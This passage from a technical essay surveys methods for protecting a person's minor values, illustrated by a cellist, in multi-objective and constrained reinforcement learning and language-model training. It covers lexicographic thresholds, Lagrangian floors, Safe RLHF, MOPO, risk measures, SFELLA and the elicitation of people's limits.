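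The earlier thresholds were 75 for health, 30 for cello and 60 for income, in that order of priority. Plans A and D meet the health threshold, and only plan D also meets the cello threshold. The agent therefore chooses plan D, even though it misses the income threshold.

With nine thresholds, checking them one by one can require solving up to nine problems. A binary search requires at most four, because it halves the remaining range each time. Binary search works here because adding a threshold can never make an impossible combination possible.

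Tercan and Prabhu warn that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to tell a problem with no solution from one the agent hasn't learned to solve yet. If the agent gives up too early, it treats the cello as impossible to protect, and the thresholds after it in the order lose their protection too.

### Larger tests

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, also project gradients but remove the need to tune thresholds. By default, to a first approximation, no step may lower a higher-priority component. For each update, the algorithm picks a random number N and works only on the first N components, so that each one gets its share of training. An agent that seldom visits the situations where a component earns rewards will estimate that component's gradient badly. When Qiu and colleagues left out the random choice of N, the agent did better on its fourth priority than on its third.

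Qiu and colleagues compared methods in a simple navigation task, with 10 runs for each. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. When they ran the algorithms from Tercan and Prabhu and from Skalse and colleagues, the agent reached the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. With the new method, the agent managed all three, but it scored 427 on reaching the goal, compared with 714 and 740 for the older methods. Qiu and colleagues blame the failures partly on settings that are hard to choose without prior knowledge, so better tuning might have helped the older methods.

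A much larger test used a simulated humanoid body, which the agent controls through 17 joint torques based on 348 measurements. Staying upright came first, moving forward second and saving energy third. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with a standard algorithm that adds the three rewards using default weights:

| | Weighted sum | Priority order |
|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 571 ± 53 | 543 ± 30 |
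| Moving forward | 62 ± 22 | 108 ± 32 |
| Energy cost (lower is better) | 27 ± 3 | 16 ± 1 |
| Total | 620 ± 68 | 624 ± 54 |

The method handled the larger problem and improved the two components with lower priority. But the component with the highest priority scored slightly lower than under the weighted sum, and the difference in the total was far smaller than the variation between the five runs. The test also had no thresholds. In the navigation task, staying on the map and avoiding the obstacle had a natural maximum. Playing the cello has no such limit, so without a threshold the agent would keep increasing it at the expense of every component with lower priority.

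*EvoIdeator* (2026) also uses a priority order, in this case to train a system that generates scientific ideas. It scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary and four secondary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number it meets out of all nine. The paper calls this scheme lexicographic, but the formula can reverse the intended order. An idea that meets four primary and all four secondary criteria earns 4 points, while one that meets only three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7.

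## Floors as constraints on learning

If all the person wants is a cello score of at least 30, the assistant doesn't need an order of priority. It can maximize one objective and treat the floor as a condition that its policy has to meet. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the multi-objective version, but the designer picks one component, or a weighted sum of several, as the main objective and gives each of the others a minimum:

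maximize V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ for every i from 1 to m

V₀ is the value of the main objective under policy π, Vᵢ is the value of the i-th protected component, and bᵢ is its floor. Many papers instead use costs that must stay below a limit, which only changes the signs.

In the table of plans, the main objective is again the weighted sum of health, income and friendship, so the cello's weight of 0.05 does not affect the choice. A cello floor of 30 rules out only plan A, and the assistant chooses plan B. A floor of 40 also rules out B and E, and the assistant chooses plan D. A floor of 60 rules out every plan, because none scores above 50 for the cello.

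### A weight that adjusts itself

An agent that has to learn its policy can't simply cross plans off a list. Most algorithms therefore turn the floors into adjustable bonuses and penalties, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ₁(V₁(π) − b₁) + … + λₘ(Vₘ(π) − bₘ)

The multipliers λᵢ can't be negative. Suppose an opponent chooses them to minimize L. If the policy misses a floor, the opponent can raise that floor's multiplier without limit, and L falls toward minus infinity. If the policy meets every floor, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to 0, which leaves L equal to V₀. The policy with the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

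In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy for the current multipliers, which is ordinary learning with a weighted sum. It then updates each multiplier, with a step size η:

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ − η × (Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ))

A component's weight therefore rises while the component is below its floor and falls once it is above.

Suppose the cello floor is 30, the step size is 0.001 and the starting weight is 0.05. Plan A wins at that weight and leaves the cello 30 points short, so the weight rises by 0.03 per round. Once the weight passes 0.20, plan B wins. But plan B is 5 points above the floor, so the weight falls by 0.005 per round until plan A wins again. The algorithm keeps switching, with six rounds of plan B for every round of plan A. The cello averages exactly 30 over the cycle, but if training stops when plan A is winning, the person gets plan A.

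Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025).

If the floor applies to the average, the best solution is a policy that picks plan A with probability 1/7 and plan B otherwise. Its main objective averages 63.5, one point more than plan B alone. In theory, the alternating method works if the agent is allowed to mix policies at random like this and at least one policy scores strictly above every floor (Slater's condition). This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that has to settle on one plan.

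The job offer that improved plan A makes this worse. The weight then settles around 0.55, where the agent switches between the improved plan A and plan D. It never chooses plan B, the best single plan that meets the floor, because at any fixed multiplier the agent still maximizes a weighted sum.

The person can use the multiplier to see how much raising the floor would lower the best achievable average score on the main objective. If the multiplier is 0.20, raising the floor by one point lowers that average by 0.2 points.

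### When no plan reaches the floor

With a floor of 60, the constrained problem has no solution, but TLO still returns plan C. A multiplier algorithm gives no explicit signal that the floor is impossible. The cello's score is at least 10 points below the floor in every round, so its weight keeps rising without settling. Once the weight passes 1.76, the agent always chooses plan C, as it does under TLO. If the designer caps the weight at 1 to keep training stable, the agent chooses plan D instead, so the choice in effect depends on the cap rather than the floor.

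An assistant that does nothing when no plan meets every floor is paralyzed again. The cello then stays at 50, still below the floor of 60 that ruled out every plan. If the person is available, though, telling them that 60 is out of reach may be more useful than choosing a plan without comment, because they can lower the floor or accept the shortfall. When several floors conflict, they also have to decide which one to relax, since the constrained problem doesn't rank them. TLO seems better suited to an assistant that must act before anyone can answer.

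### Floors in language-model training

Researchers now use floors to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to score highly on a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Safe RLHF* (2023) added a separate model that scores harm, and maximized helpfulness while limiting the average harm score. The limit originally applied to every response, but that was too difficult to guarantee. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the method adjusts the multiplier alongside the language model throughout training.

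Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, set floors directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. Their method, MOPO, maximizes the probability that people prefer the model's answer to an alternative on a primary objective. For each secondary objective, the same probability has to stay above a floor between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference version. For given multipliers, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to

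exp((p + λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …)/τ)

Here p is the answer's chance of winning on the primary objective, each q is its chance of winning on a secondary one, and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.5, an answer that wins 20 percentage points more often on a secondary objective becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five models, from the small phi-1.5 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three objectives:

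| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| PARM, which takes the user's weights as input | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Humour is the closest thing here to a minor component, and its score collapses when training ignores it. MOPO keeps all three scores positive, although PARM, an earlier method, scores higher on harmlessness. With two objectives, MOPO usually did better than the alternatives. On Zephyr, it scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, against 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM. But on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, PARM was slightly more helpful than MOPO and equally harmless.

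MOPO's floors also move during training. Agnihotri and colleagues say that designers don't know the right levels in practice, so the algorithm regularly resets each floor to a set fraction of the level the model has reached. A floor can rise if the component improves, but it can also sink if the component gets worse, which is the same problem a tolerance has when its baseline moves. With a fraction of 0.9, a cello score of 50 could fall to 29.5 after five resets. To prevent this, the designer would also have to keep a fixed floor.

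*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) presents a method meant to stop the switching between policies. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all rounds of training approaches the best solution, but users receive the model from the last round. The "optimistic" method extrapolates the trend by doubling the current shortfall and subtracting the previous one. If the cello was 10 points short in the last round and is 4 points short now, 2 × 4 − 10 = −2, so the algorithm treats the cello as already 2 points above its floor and starts lowering its weight before the weight overshoots.

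Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best solution if the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. For a neural network, they prove only that it ends up in a neighbourhood of the best solution, and the neighbourhood's size depends on the errors in estimating each update. Both results assume Slater's condition, so they don't cover floors that no policy can meet. They also assume bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every possible answer some probability.

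Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 prompts, with step sizes deliberately set large enough to destabilize the standard method. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept competitive rewards, while the standard version became less safe. This is evidence that the optimistic version still works when step sizes are badly chosen, but a well-tuned standard method might do just as well. They also used PPO, a common approximation, instead of the exact update in the proof.

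A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes several scores for each answer and compares them with thresholds in order of priority. The first score above its threshold triggers a fallback, such as declining to answer. Joshi and colleagues tested the system on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with two harmfulness scores and one uncertainty score, using 500 examples to set the thresholds and 500 to test them. The average penalty for each fallback came close to its target.

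Those targets limit how much the filters block, not how much harm gets through. Suppose an assistant may block at most 10 percent of proposed changes to protect the cello playing. The method sets the threshold so that the filter blocks the riskiest 10 percent. If 15 percent of proposals would end the cello playing, a third of those still pass, even with perfect risk scores. An assistant might need both a limit on blocking and a floor for the cello playing. The method guarantees the blocking limits only on average, and only if they are achievable and new cases come from the same source as the examples used to set the thresholds.

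### From harmlessness to the cello

The methods in all of these papers protect attributes of a model's answers, such as harmlessness or faithfulness to a source text, rather than the minor parts of one person's values. The mathematics carries over easily, because a multiplier depends on the shortfall and not on how much the person cares about the component. A floor can therefore protect the cello, which has a weight of 0.05, just as it protects health.

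Applying these methods to one person assumes that somebody has listed the cello as a component of that person's preferences and can measure it. MOPO's dialogue task used 160,000 prompts with human judgements, and nobody could answer that many questions about their own music. A model could start from other people's answers, but then the floor would partly protect what cellists in general value.

It also assumes that there are many similar cases to learn from. If each of the 500 examples in *MultiRisk* were a week of someone's life, collecting them would take almost ten years, and the person's interests would probably change in that time.

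The most doubtful assumption is that an average is what matters, since the cellist lives through the coming year only once.

### What an average floor permits

The earlier coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages 0.5 on each component, so it meets a floor of 0.4 on both averages, although every run leaves one component at zero. The balanced option, (0.4, 0.4), also meets the floors, but its total is 0.8 and the coin toss's is 1, so an agent that maximizes the total chooses the coin toss.

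Li and colleagues use a small example with the same property, although their purpose is to demonstrate stable training. One answer scores 1 for usefulness and −0.7 for safety, and the other scores 0 and 0.3. Average safety must be at least 0, so the best permitted policy gives the unsafe answer 30 percent of the time. Their method reliably converges to that policy.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, and any cost above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one response is unsafe. They also found the effect in a trained model. When they applied the *Safe RLHF* method to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the average cost fell to −6.92, but only 76.74 percent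 of the responses individually met the limit.

Averages can even make conflicting floors look compatible. No plan in the table meets all three floors of 75 for health, 60 for income and 30 for cello. But a lottery that picks plans A and B with probability 3/11 each, and plan D with probability 5/11, meets them exactly on average. An assistant that checked only averages would count the floors as met, even though the person would have a 27 percent chance of giving up the cello.

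For tasks with no fixed end, Agnihotri uses a limit on the long-run average cost per step. Such a floor permits ten years without any cello, because no finite period changes an average over an unlimited future.

### Stricter floors and their costs

The most direct remedy is to apply the floor to each case, which for the cellist means each possible year. Peng and colleagues do this by penalizing only violations. For the cello, the penalty would be the average of

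max(0, 30 − cello score)

A surplus in one year then can't make up for a shortfall in another. The earlier gamble, with equal chances of 70 and 0, averages 35 and so meets a floor of 30 on the average, but its average shortfall is 15.

In Peng and colleagues' tests, the stricter rule improved safety without making the models less helpful on average:

| Model and training | Responses within the limit | Change in helpfulness |
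|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, average limit | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, limit per response | 91.46% | +0.16 |
| Alpaca 7B, average limit | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca 7B, limit per response | 96.08% | +1.01 |

Even so, about one in twelve responses from the Llama model still exceeded the limit. The theory is also weaker. An average shortfall can't be less than 0, so no policy can satisfy this constraint with a margin, as Slater's condition requires. Peng and colleagues instead use a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap.

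Requiring the floor to hold in every case can also bring back paralysis. If every plan, including doing nothing, carries a small risk of an injury that ends the cello playing, then no plan is certain to meet the floor.

A risk measure offers a compromise. Conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Suppose plan B leaves the cello at 35 but carries a probability p of reducing it to 0. As long as p is at most 10 percent, the average over the worst tenth is

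35 × (0.1 − p)/0.1

If p is 0.1 percent, the worst tenth of years averages 34.65, so the plan meets a floor of 30. If p is 2 percent, the average is 28 and the plan fails. The highest acceptable risk is about 1.4 percent. The even gamble fails because its worst tenth averages 0. But someone has to choose what share of the worst years to average, and learning takes more data because only the worst 100 of 1,000 simulated years count directly toward the estimate.

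High-probability guarantees, which Cho and colleagues also ask for, protect against a policy that meets the floor only by chance in the sampled data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adopts a framework that does.

Suppose the floor for cello is 30, and plan B's cello score averages 35 over 25 simulated years, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√25 = 2, so we can be about 95 percent confident that the true average is above 35 − 1.645 × 2 = 31.7, and the plan meets the floor. If the standard deviation is 20, the lower bound falls to 28.4, and the assistant has to reject the plan even though its estimated average is still 35. Simulating 100 years instead of 25 would bring the bound back to 31.7.

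Greater confidence about an average doesn't protect individual cases. After 1,000 simulated years, the even gamble between 70 and 0 would also pass this test comfortably. To exclude it, the designer has to apply the test to the share of years that fall below the floor.

### When the score behind the floor is wrong

Agnihotri and colleagues note that floors need more accurate estimates than the main objective does. Estimates of the main objective are useful as long as they rank the options correctly, but whether a plan passes a floor depends on its estimated level. Overstating every plan's health score by 10 points doesn't change the assistant's choice, while overstating every cello score by 10 points lets a plan with a true score of 20 pass a floor of 30.

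Maximization makes this error more likely to matter. Cello playing takes time the agent could use to raise the main objective, so the agent tends to give up any surplus and end close to the floor, where even a small overestimate hides a violation. It also tends to favour plans whose cello scores are overestimated, because those plans seem to leave more time for everything else.

MOPO guards against chance errors by requiring a pessimistic estimate of a component's score to clear the floor. The algorithm reweights the examples, within a set distance of the original data, to make that estimate as low as possible. A larger distance makes the estimate more cautious. But this doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Suppose the assistant scores the cello by the hours of practice in the person's calendar. It could meet the floor by scheduling practice at 11 at night after long shifts,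 and a more cautious estimate of the hours wouldn't fix that.

Testing with the same score that guided training can hide such mistakes. Peng and colleagues used one cost model for both training and evaluation, and also evaluated the responses with GPT-4. The cost model rated 96.08 percent of the responses from their Alpaca model as safe, while GPT-4 rated 72.03 percent as safe. The two evaluations also ranked two older methods differently. *Safe RLHF* scored as safer than SACPO under the cost model, by 90.58 to 80.72 percent, but as less safe under GPT-4, by 51.16 to 59.50 percent. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, so these gaps don't measure the cost model's error directly, but they are a good reason to check a floor against evidence not used in training. For the cellist, that could simply mean asking how the playing is going. If they have barely touched the instrument for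 a month and the score is still 35, the score has to be corrected first.

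## Choosing the floors and dividing values into components

A floor of 30 can protect the person's cello playing only after somebody has made it a component, put it on a scale and picked the number 30. Every rule described so far depends on choices like these. They can matter more than the rule itself, because if a component is badly defined or a floor is badly set, the assistant can end the cello playing and still satisfy every constraint.

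### Merging and splitting

Suppose the assistant has a leisure component instead of one for the cello. Its score is the average of cello and reading, which both start at 50. Plan A ends the cello playing, so cello falls to 0, but the free evenings raise reading to 80, and leisure falls only to 40. A floor of 30 on leisure permits the plan, and the person sees only a moderate drop in leisure.

Splitting the cello too finely has the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant scores practice, concerts and lessons separately, all at 50, and the person wants to give up most lessons to join a second quartet. The scores would become 20 for lessons, 55 for practice and 80 for concerts. The average would rise to about 52, but both the strict improvement rule and a floor of 30 on each part would forbid the change. If changes help or harm each component at random, replacing one cello component with three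 also cuts the share of changes that harm nothing from 1 in 16 to 1 in 64. The actual reduction is smaller because the three parts tend to rise and fall together.

A weighted sum avoids both problems if the designer divides the cello's weight of 0.05 equally among the three parts, because the total stays the same. So how the designer divides values into components matters far more for the rules that protect minor components than for the weighted sum they replace.

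Developers merge components in practice too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's language model InstructGPT. Human annotators considered whether its answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training method reduced their feedback to a single reward.

One way to test a division is to ask what the person would trade. Cello and reading belong in one component only if the person wouldn't mind losing either one if they got enough of the other, and most cellists would mind. Lessons and concerts can share a component if the person is happy to swap one for the other.

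*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as non-instrumental criteria for choosing, meaning things people consider for their own sake. This suggests another test for whether something should be a component. If practice matters only because it makes concerts possible, it needs no floor of its own, since any harm from lost practice will show up in the concert score. If the person loves a quiet hour of scales for its own sake, practice is a component too. But this test doesn't settle how finely to divide values, because someone can value both music in general and the cello in particular for their own sake.

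*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes values and preferences as a hierarchy, and the assistant can set floors at different levels of it. For example, playing the cello could have a floor as a whole while practice, concerts and lessons have none, so the person can rearrange their playing freely but can't lose it unnoticed.

Someone still has to work out the hierarchy. Grouping by similarity, as in Armstrong's method for partial preferences, requires asking the person few questions, but similar activities aren't always interchangeable. A program that compares descriptions would probably group playing the cello with listening to recordings because both are music, and it might miss that the person goes to rehearsals mainly to see friends.

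Asking the person addresses this directly, but people don't always have an answer ready. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) points out that users may struggle to articulate their values or to tell which behaviour fits them, and presents a system that helps them refine their definitions. One of its examples is respect, which in a household assistant could mean polite language or protecting privacy. A single respect score could hide the fact that a polite assistant shares private information with the neighbours.

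Asking about every pair of activities also takes 190 questions for 20 activities. A reasonable compromise is to group the activities by similarity first, then ask, for each one, whether the person would mind losing it if the rest of its group grew. That takes 20 questions, and the answers can correct a bad grouping.

### Zero and the unit

If outcomes are certain, a fixed floor needs only a scale that ranks them correctly. If cello scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 10, with a floor of 3, the same plans would pass. Stretching one part of the scale also changes nothing if the designer moves the floor to match. Where the scale puts zero and how large its units are matter once a rule does arithmetic with the scores.

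A floor set at 60 percent of the baseline depends on where the scale's zero is. With the baseline at 50, the floor is 30, and plan A fails with a score of 0. If the designer adds 100 to every cello score, the baseline becomes 150 and the floor becomes 90. Plan A now scores 100 and passes, although it still ends the cello playing.

Whether an average score meets a floor depends on the scale used. The earlier gamble between 70 and 0 averages 35, which meets a floor of 30. If the designer instead records the square root of each score, the gamble averages about 4.2, which is below the converted floor of about 5.5. Both scales rank single outcomes identically, so the person's ranking of those outcomes can't show which scale is right, but their attitude to gambles might.

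Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested how sensitive a thresholded order is to the scale of the rewards. In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a goal quickly without leaving doors open behind it. The agent that used a thresholded order scored 43 after training, the best result of any agent in the test. Dividing the penalty for open doors by 10 lowered its score to 25, the same as that of an agent that added the two rewards. Multiplying the other reward by anything from 0.01 to 100 made no difference, as one would expect if the threshold suited only the original units of the protected component.

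A designer can make such mistakes less likely by tying the numbers to descriptions, because a bare number is hard to judge. For example, if 0 means that the person no longer plays, 30 means one rehearsal a week and enough practice to keep up, and 50 means their life as it is now, the person can judge whether 30 is enough.

### Three places to measure from

As the comparison of thresholds and slack showed, a fixed level and a distance from the best attainable score can lead to different choices. A floor can also be a distance from the status quo. All three can put the cello's floor at 30 today, but they separate as soon as circumstances change:

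| Situation | Status quo | Best attainable | Fixed floor | 20 below status quo | 20 below best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A busy winter | 25 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| A good orchestra opens nearby | 50 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A hand injury | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that sets the floor relative to the status quo treats a temporary dip after a busy winter as normal, and would let the playing almost disappear. If the assistant instead sets the floor relative to the best attainable score, it requires a score of 60 when the orchestra opens, which is more than the person has now, even though they may not want to join.

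Which kind of floor fits depends on why the person wants one. Someone who needs to keep up with a quartet has a fixed level in mind, at least until the quartet changes. Someone who mainly dislikes disruption cares about the distance from the status quo. A young player who hopes for a career may care about the distance from the best they could do. The fixed level still seems the safest default, because an assistant that can't meet a floor of 30 has a reason to ask the person, whereas one whose floor has slipped to 5 doesn't.

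The reference point also affects the floor people give when asked. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, discuss values that people say they would never trade. They note that some people refuse to destroy a forest for an economic gain but would destroy it to prevent an economic loss, and that the way a choice is described easily changes what counts as a gain or a loss. The assistant could ask the cellist about giving up lessons "to earn more" or "to avoid falling behind" and get two different floors for the same plan.

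In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, by contrast, people with strong protected values showed no framing effects, while those with few such values showed clear ones. A minor component is unlikely to be a strongly protected value, so the floor a person gives for it may still depend on framing. The assistant should probably ask both ways and treat a large difference between the answers as a sign that the person hasn't settled on a floor.

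### The assistant stops at the floor

An AI that maximizes something else will usually push a component down to its floor and leave it there, though people often think of a minimum as a safety net they will rarely need.

Take the person with 20 free hours again, with constant returns and the same weights. If c is the cello's share of the time, the total is

0.95(1 − c) + 0.05c = 0.95 − 0.90c

The total falls as c rises, so the assistant chooses the smallest c that it may. With a floor of 0.1, the cello gets exactly 0.1, or two hours a week. If the person now plays for ten hours a week, the results are:

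| Floor | Cello per week | Playing lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 hours | 100% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2 hours | 80% | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 6 hours | 40% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 10 hours | 0% | 0.50 |

A floor of 0.1 therefore permits four-fifths of the loss it was supposed to prevent.

Plan B left the cello 5 points above its floor only because the table had so few plans to choose from. An assistant with thousands of plans would probably find one that scores 30 or 31 for the cello and does slightly better on everything else.

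The logarithmic curve leaves the cello 0.05 even without a floor, so a floor of 0.03 would change nothing, but a floor of 0.1 would again determine the result.

So the person should set each floor at a level they would be content to live with for the whole year, rather than the least they could bear, because that is probably the level they will get. This leads to higher floors, which quickly take up the budget if there are many components. Ten hobbies with a floor of 0.1 each would use all of it and leave the assistant nothing to decide.

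The multipliers from constrained learning can show when a floor is affecting the result. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which sets floors on the secondary qualities of a language model's answers, notes that a multiplier of 0 means the constraint is met with room to spare. If the cello's multiplier is positive, the assistant is keeping the cello at its floor and would go lower if the floor allowed it. The assistant could then tell the person this and ask whether they still find that level acceptable.

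### One point above and one point below

With a floor of 30, as with a threshold in TLO, falling one point short decides the choice, while the 20 points above the floor can count for almost nothing. People's feelings about an instrument don't change that abruptly at one number.

Smith and colleagues propose a smooth alternative called SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It converts each component's score x, measured from a zero point, into a utility and adds the utilities up:

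f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ if x is 0 or below

Each additional gain counts for less, and each additional loss counts for more. Smith and colleagues call this a soft maximin because it gives priority to the worst-off component without ignoring the others.

For the table of plans, we can put the zero point at the baseline of 50. We must also decide how many points make up one unit of x. The totals for two choices are:

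| | One unit = 10 points | One unit = 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | −144.08 | −0.66 |
| Plan B | −0.77 | 0.43 |
| Plan C | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Plan D | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Plan E | −4.37 | 0.05 |

The smaller unit leads to plan D and the larger one to plan B. Plan A is worse than the baseline in both cases, partly because SFELLA has no weights and treats the cello as equal to health. There is no jump anywhere, but the choice of unit now has much of the influence that the floor had before. The division into components also matters, because splitting the cello into three parts that always move together triples its influence.

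Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a thresholded order on four small simulated tasks. In BreakableBottles, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and has to deliver two. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10 percent chance on each square of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks. The agent earns 25 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per step. A separate reward penalizes bottles on the floor. For the final score, the researchers also deducted 50 points for each broken bottle, a penalty not included in the agent's rewards.

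Over 5,000 rounds of learning, SFELLA averaged 6.54 points and the thresholded order 1.81. After learning, both scored 36.00, so SFELLA's advantage came entirely from making fewer mistakes while learning. The thresholded agent sometimes became paralyzed during learning. Once it had picked up two bottles, it couldn't put one down, and every step toward the destination risked breaking one. An assistant that learned from someone's actual life would do less damage if it avoided such phases.

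SFELLA also did slightly better during learning on two of the other tasks, but it did much worse on Sokoban, where the agent has to push a box out of its way without getting it stuck in a corner. After learning, SFELLA averaged 4.36 points on Sokoban, against 40.00 for the thresholded order. SFELLA also reached 40.00 when the researchers multiplied the penalty for moving the box by 10, so the smooth function needed the right scale as much as the threshold did.

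SFELLA does not guarantee a minimum for each component. With a unit of 50 points, losing the cello entirely lowers the total score by 1.72, and raising the other three components by 39 points each makes up for it. In another of Smith and colleagues' tests, an agent collected food, drink and gold. When gold became 16 times as valuable, the SFELLA agent accepted small losses of food and drink in return for much more gold. That seems sensible for small losses, but the formula sets no level at which such trades must stop.

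An upper limit on scores can still create an approximate minimum. With a unit of 10 points, the most that health, income and friendship can gain together is 3 × ln 6, or about 5.4. That can't make up for a fall of more than about 18.5 points in the cello score, so the assistant would never prefer a plan with a cello score below 31 to the baseline. If the gains had no upper limit, they could grow large enough to make up for any fall in the cello score.

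A designer could also combine the two approaches by setting a low floor that rules out ending the cello playing and using a smooth function above it. The jump at the floor would remain, but the assistant would no longer ignore reductions in playing that stay above it.

### Asking people for their limits

Designers sometimes set floors without consulting the people affected. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* builds on Herbert Simon's idea that people often pursue one main goal and settle for "good enough" on the rest. To find a floor for harmlessness, its researchers generated answers with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them from −36 to 0 with a reward model and had GPT-4 judge which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or higher harmless, which suggested a floor of −12. The researchers say that choosing a threshold is not particularly hard for a given reward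 model, and that human feedback could refine it. But they grouped the answers in bands six points wide, so the test can't show how safe answers scoring just above −12 are, and a system that maximizes something else is likely to end up there. GPT-4 also can't judge how much cello is enough for one particular person.

Few studies ask people for their own limits, and most of those deal with moral issues and consumer choices. Baron and Leshner's experiments are among the most detailed. In the first, they read 50 students 13 situations, such as buying clothes made with child labour or cutting down an old-growth forest. On average, the students called 57 percent of the situations unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked for counterexamples, the students found one for about half of these absolute answers but gave up only about 10 percent of them.

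In the fourth experiment, with 63 people, some participants had to think of benefits that might justify half of the items on their list. The share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent for those items and stayed about the same for the others, at 46 and 47 percent. So brief reflection changes some absolute answers but not most, and people don't seem to reflect on the other items unless asked.

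In the fifth experiment, 52 people imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two government programmes. In 66 percent of the conflicts between two protected programmes, they didn't consider it immoral to cut either one to save the other. In the last two experiments, people were less likely to insist on an absolute value when the harm was small or unlikely.

This suggests that an assistant should challenge a floor before relying on it. If the cellist says "never below 30", the assistant could ask whether a year at 28 would be acceptable if it came with a cure for chronic back pain. But the studies concern forests, species and civil rights. People might be more willing to compromise on a hobby, or less willing because it is their own.

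Baron and Leshner add that protected values seem to be about actions more than consequences. People with such values are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. A cellist who says "don't touch my music" may mean that the assistant mustn't cancel rehearsals, while accepting that the playing could fade by itself. A floor of 30 on the cello score wouldn't capture this wish, because it would let the assistant cancel rehearsals as long as the score stayed at 30 and make it intervene if the score drifted to 29.

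*Should all choices count?* (2009) comes closer to eliciting actual floors. It draws on 419 usable questionnaires from tourists who had come to see mountain gorillas in Rwanda. Each tourist made nine choices between treks that differed in group size, length, other wildlife, price and the share of revenue going to local people. They also stated their limits, such as the largest acceptable group, the smallest acceptable share for the community and the most they would pay above the permit price, which was then $375. Half gave their limits before making the choices and half afterwards.

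Some tourists chose treks that broke limits they had stated. The study distinguishes hard cut-offs, which rule an option out, from soft ones, which make it less attractive but can be outweighed by its other qualities. It reports that soft cut-offs fitted people's choices better in earlier studies of car rental and health care. If so, many stated limits work like the steep penalty discussed earlier rather than like a floor.

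Another explanation is that the choices were careless. The researchers assumed this for large violations of the price limit and counted them as decisions not to go, which noticeably changed their estimates of what people would pay. They acknowledge they can't fully explain the violations. An assistant would face the same uncertainty if the cellist set a floor of 30 and then picked a plan that scored 25. The floor might have been too high, or the cellist might have overlooked how the plan would affect their playing. The assistant can find out by pointing out the conflict before acting on the choice.

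Asking people to set limits may itself affect what they choose. Moser and Raffaelli (2014) noted that researchers had paid little attention to this effect, and examined how self-reported cut-offs affect the consistency of choices. The field still lacks a study that asks people to set minimum levels for their own minor values, has an assistant apply them, and checks a year later whether the people are satisfied.

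### When the person changes

A floor that was right for someone at age 30 can be wrong at 40. Suppose the cellist has taken up climbing and lost interest in the quartet. If the floor for the cello stays the same, the assistant keeps scheduling rehearsals and turning down climbing trips to protect a preference the cellist no longer has.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it becomes unclear what alignment with someone means once their preferences change. It proposes aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead. By that standard, the cellist must be able to lower the floor, since it is there to stop the AI from trading the cello away, not to make the cellist keep playing.

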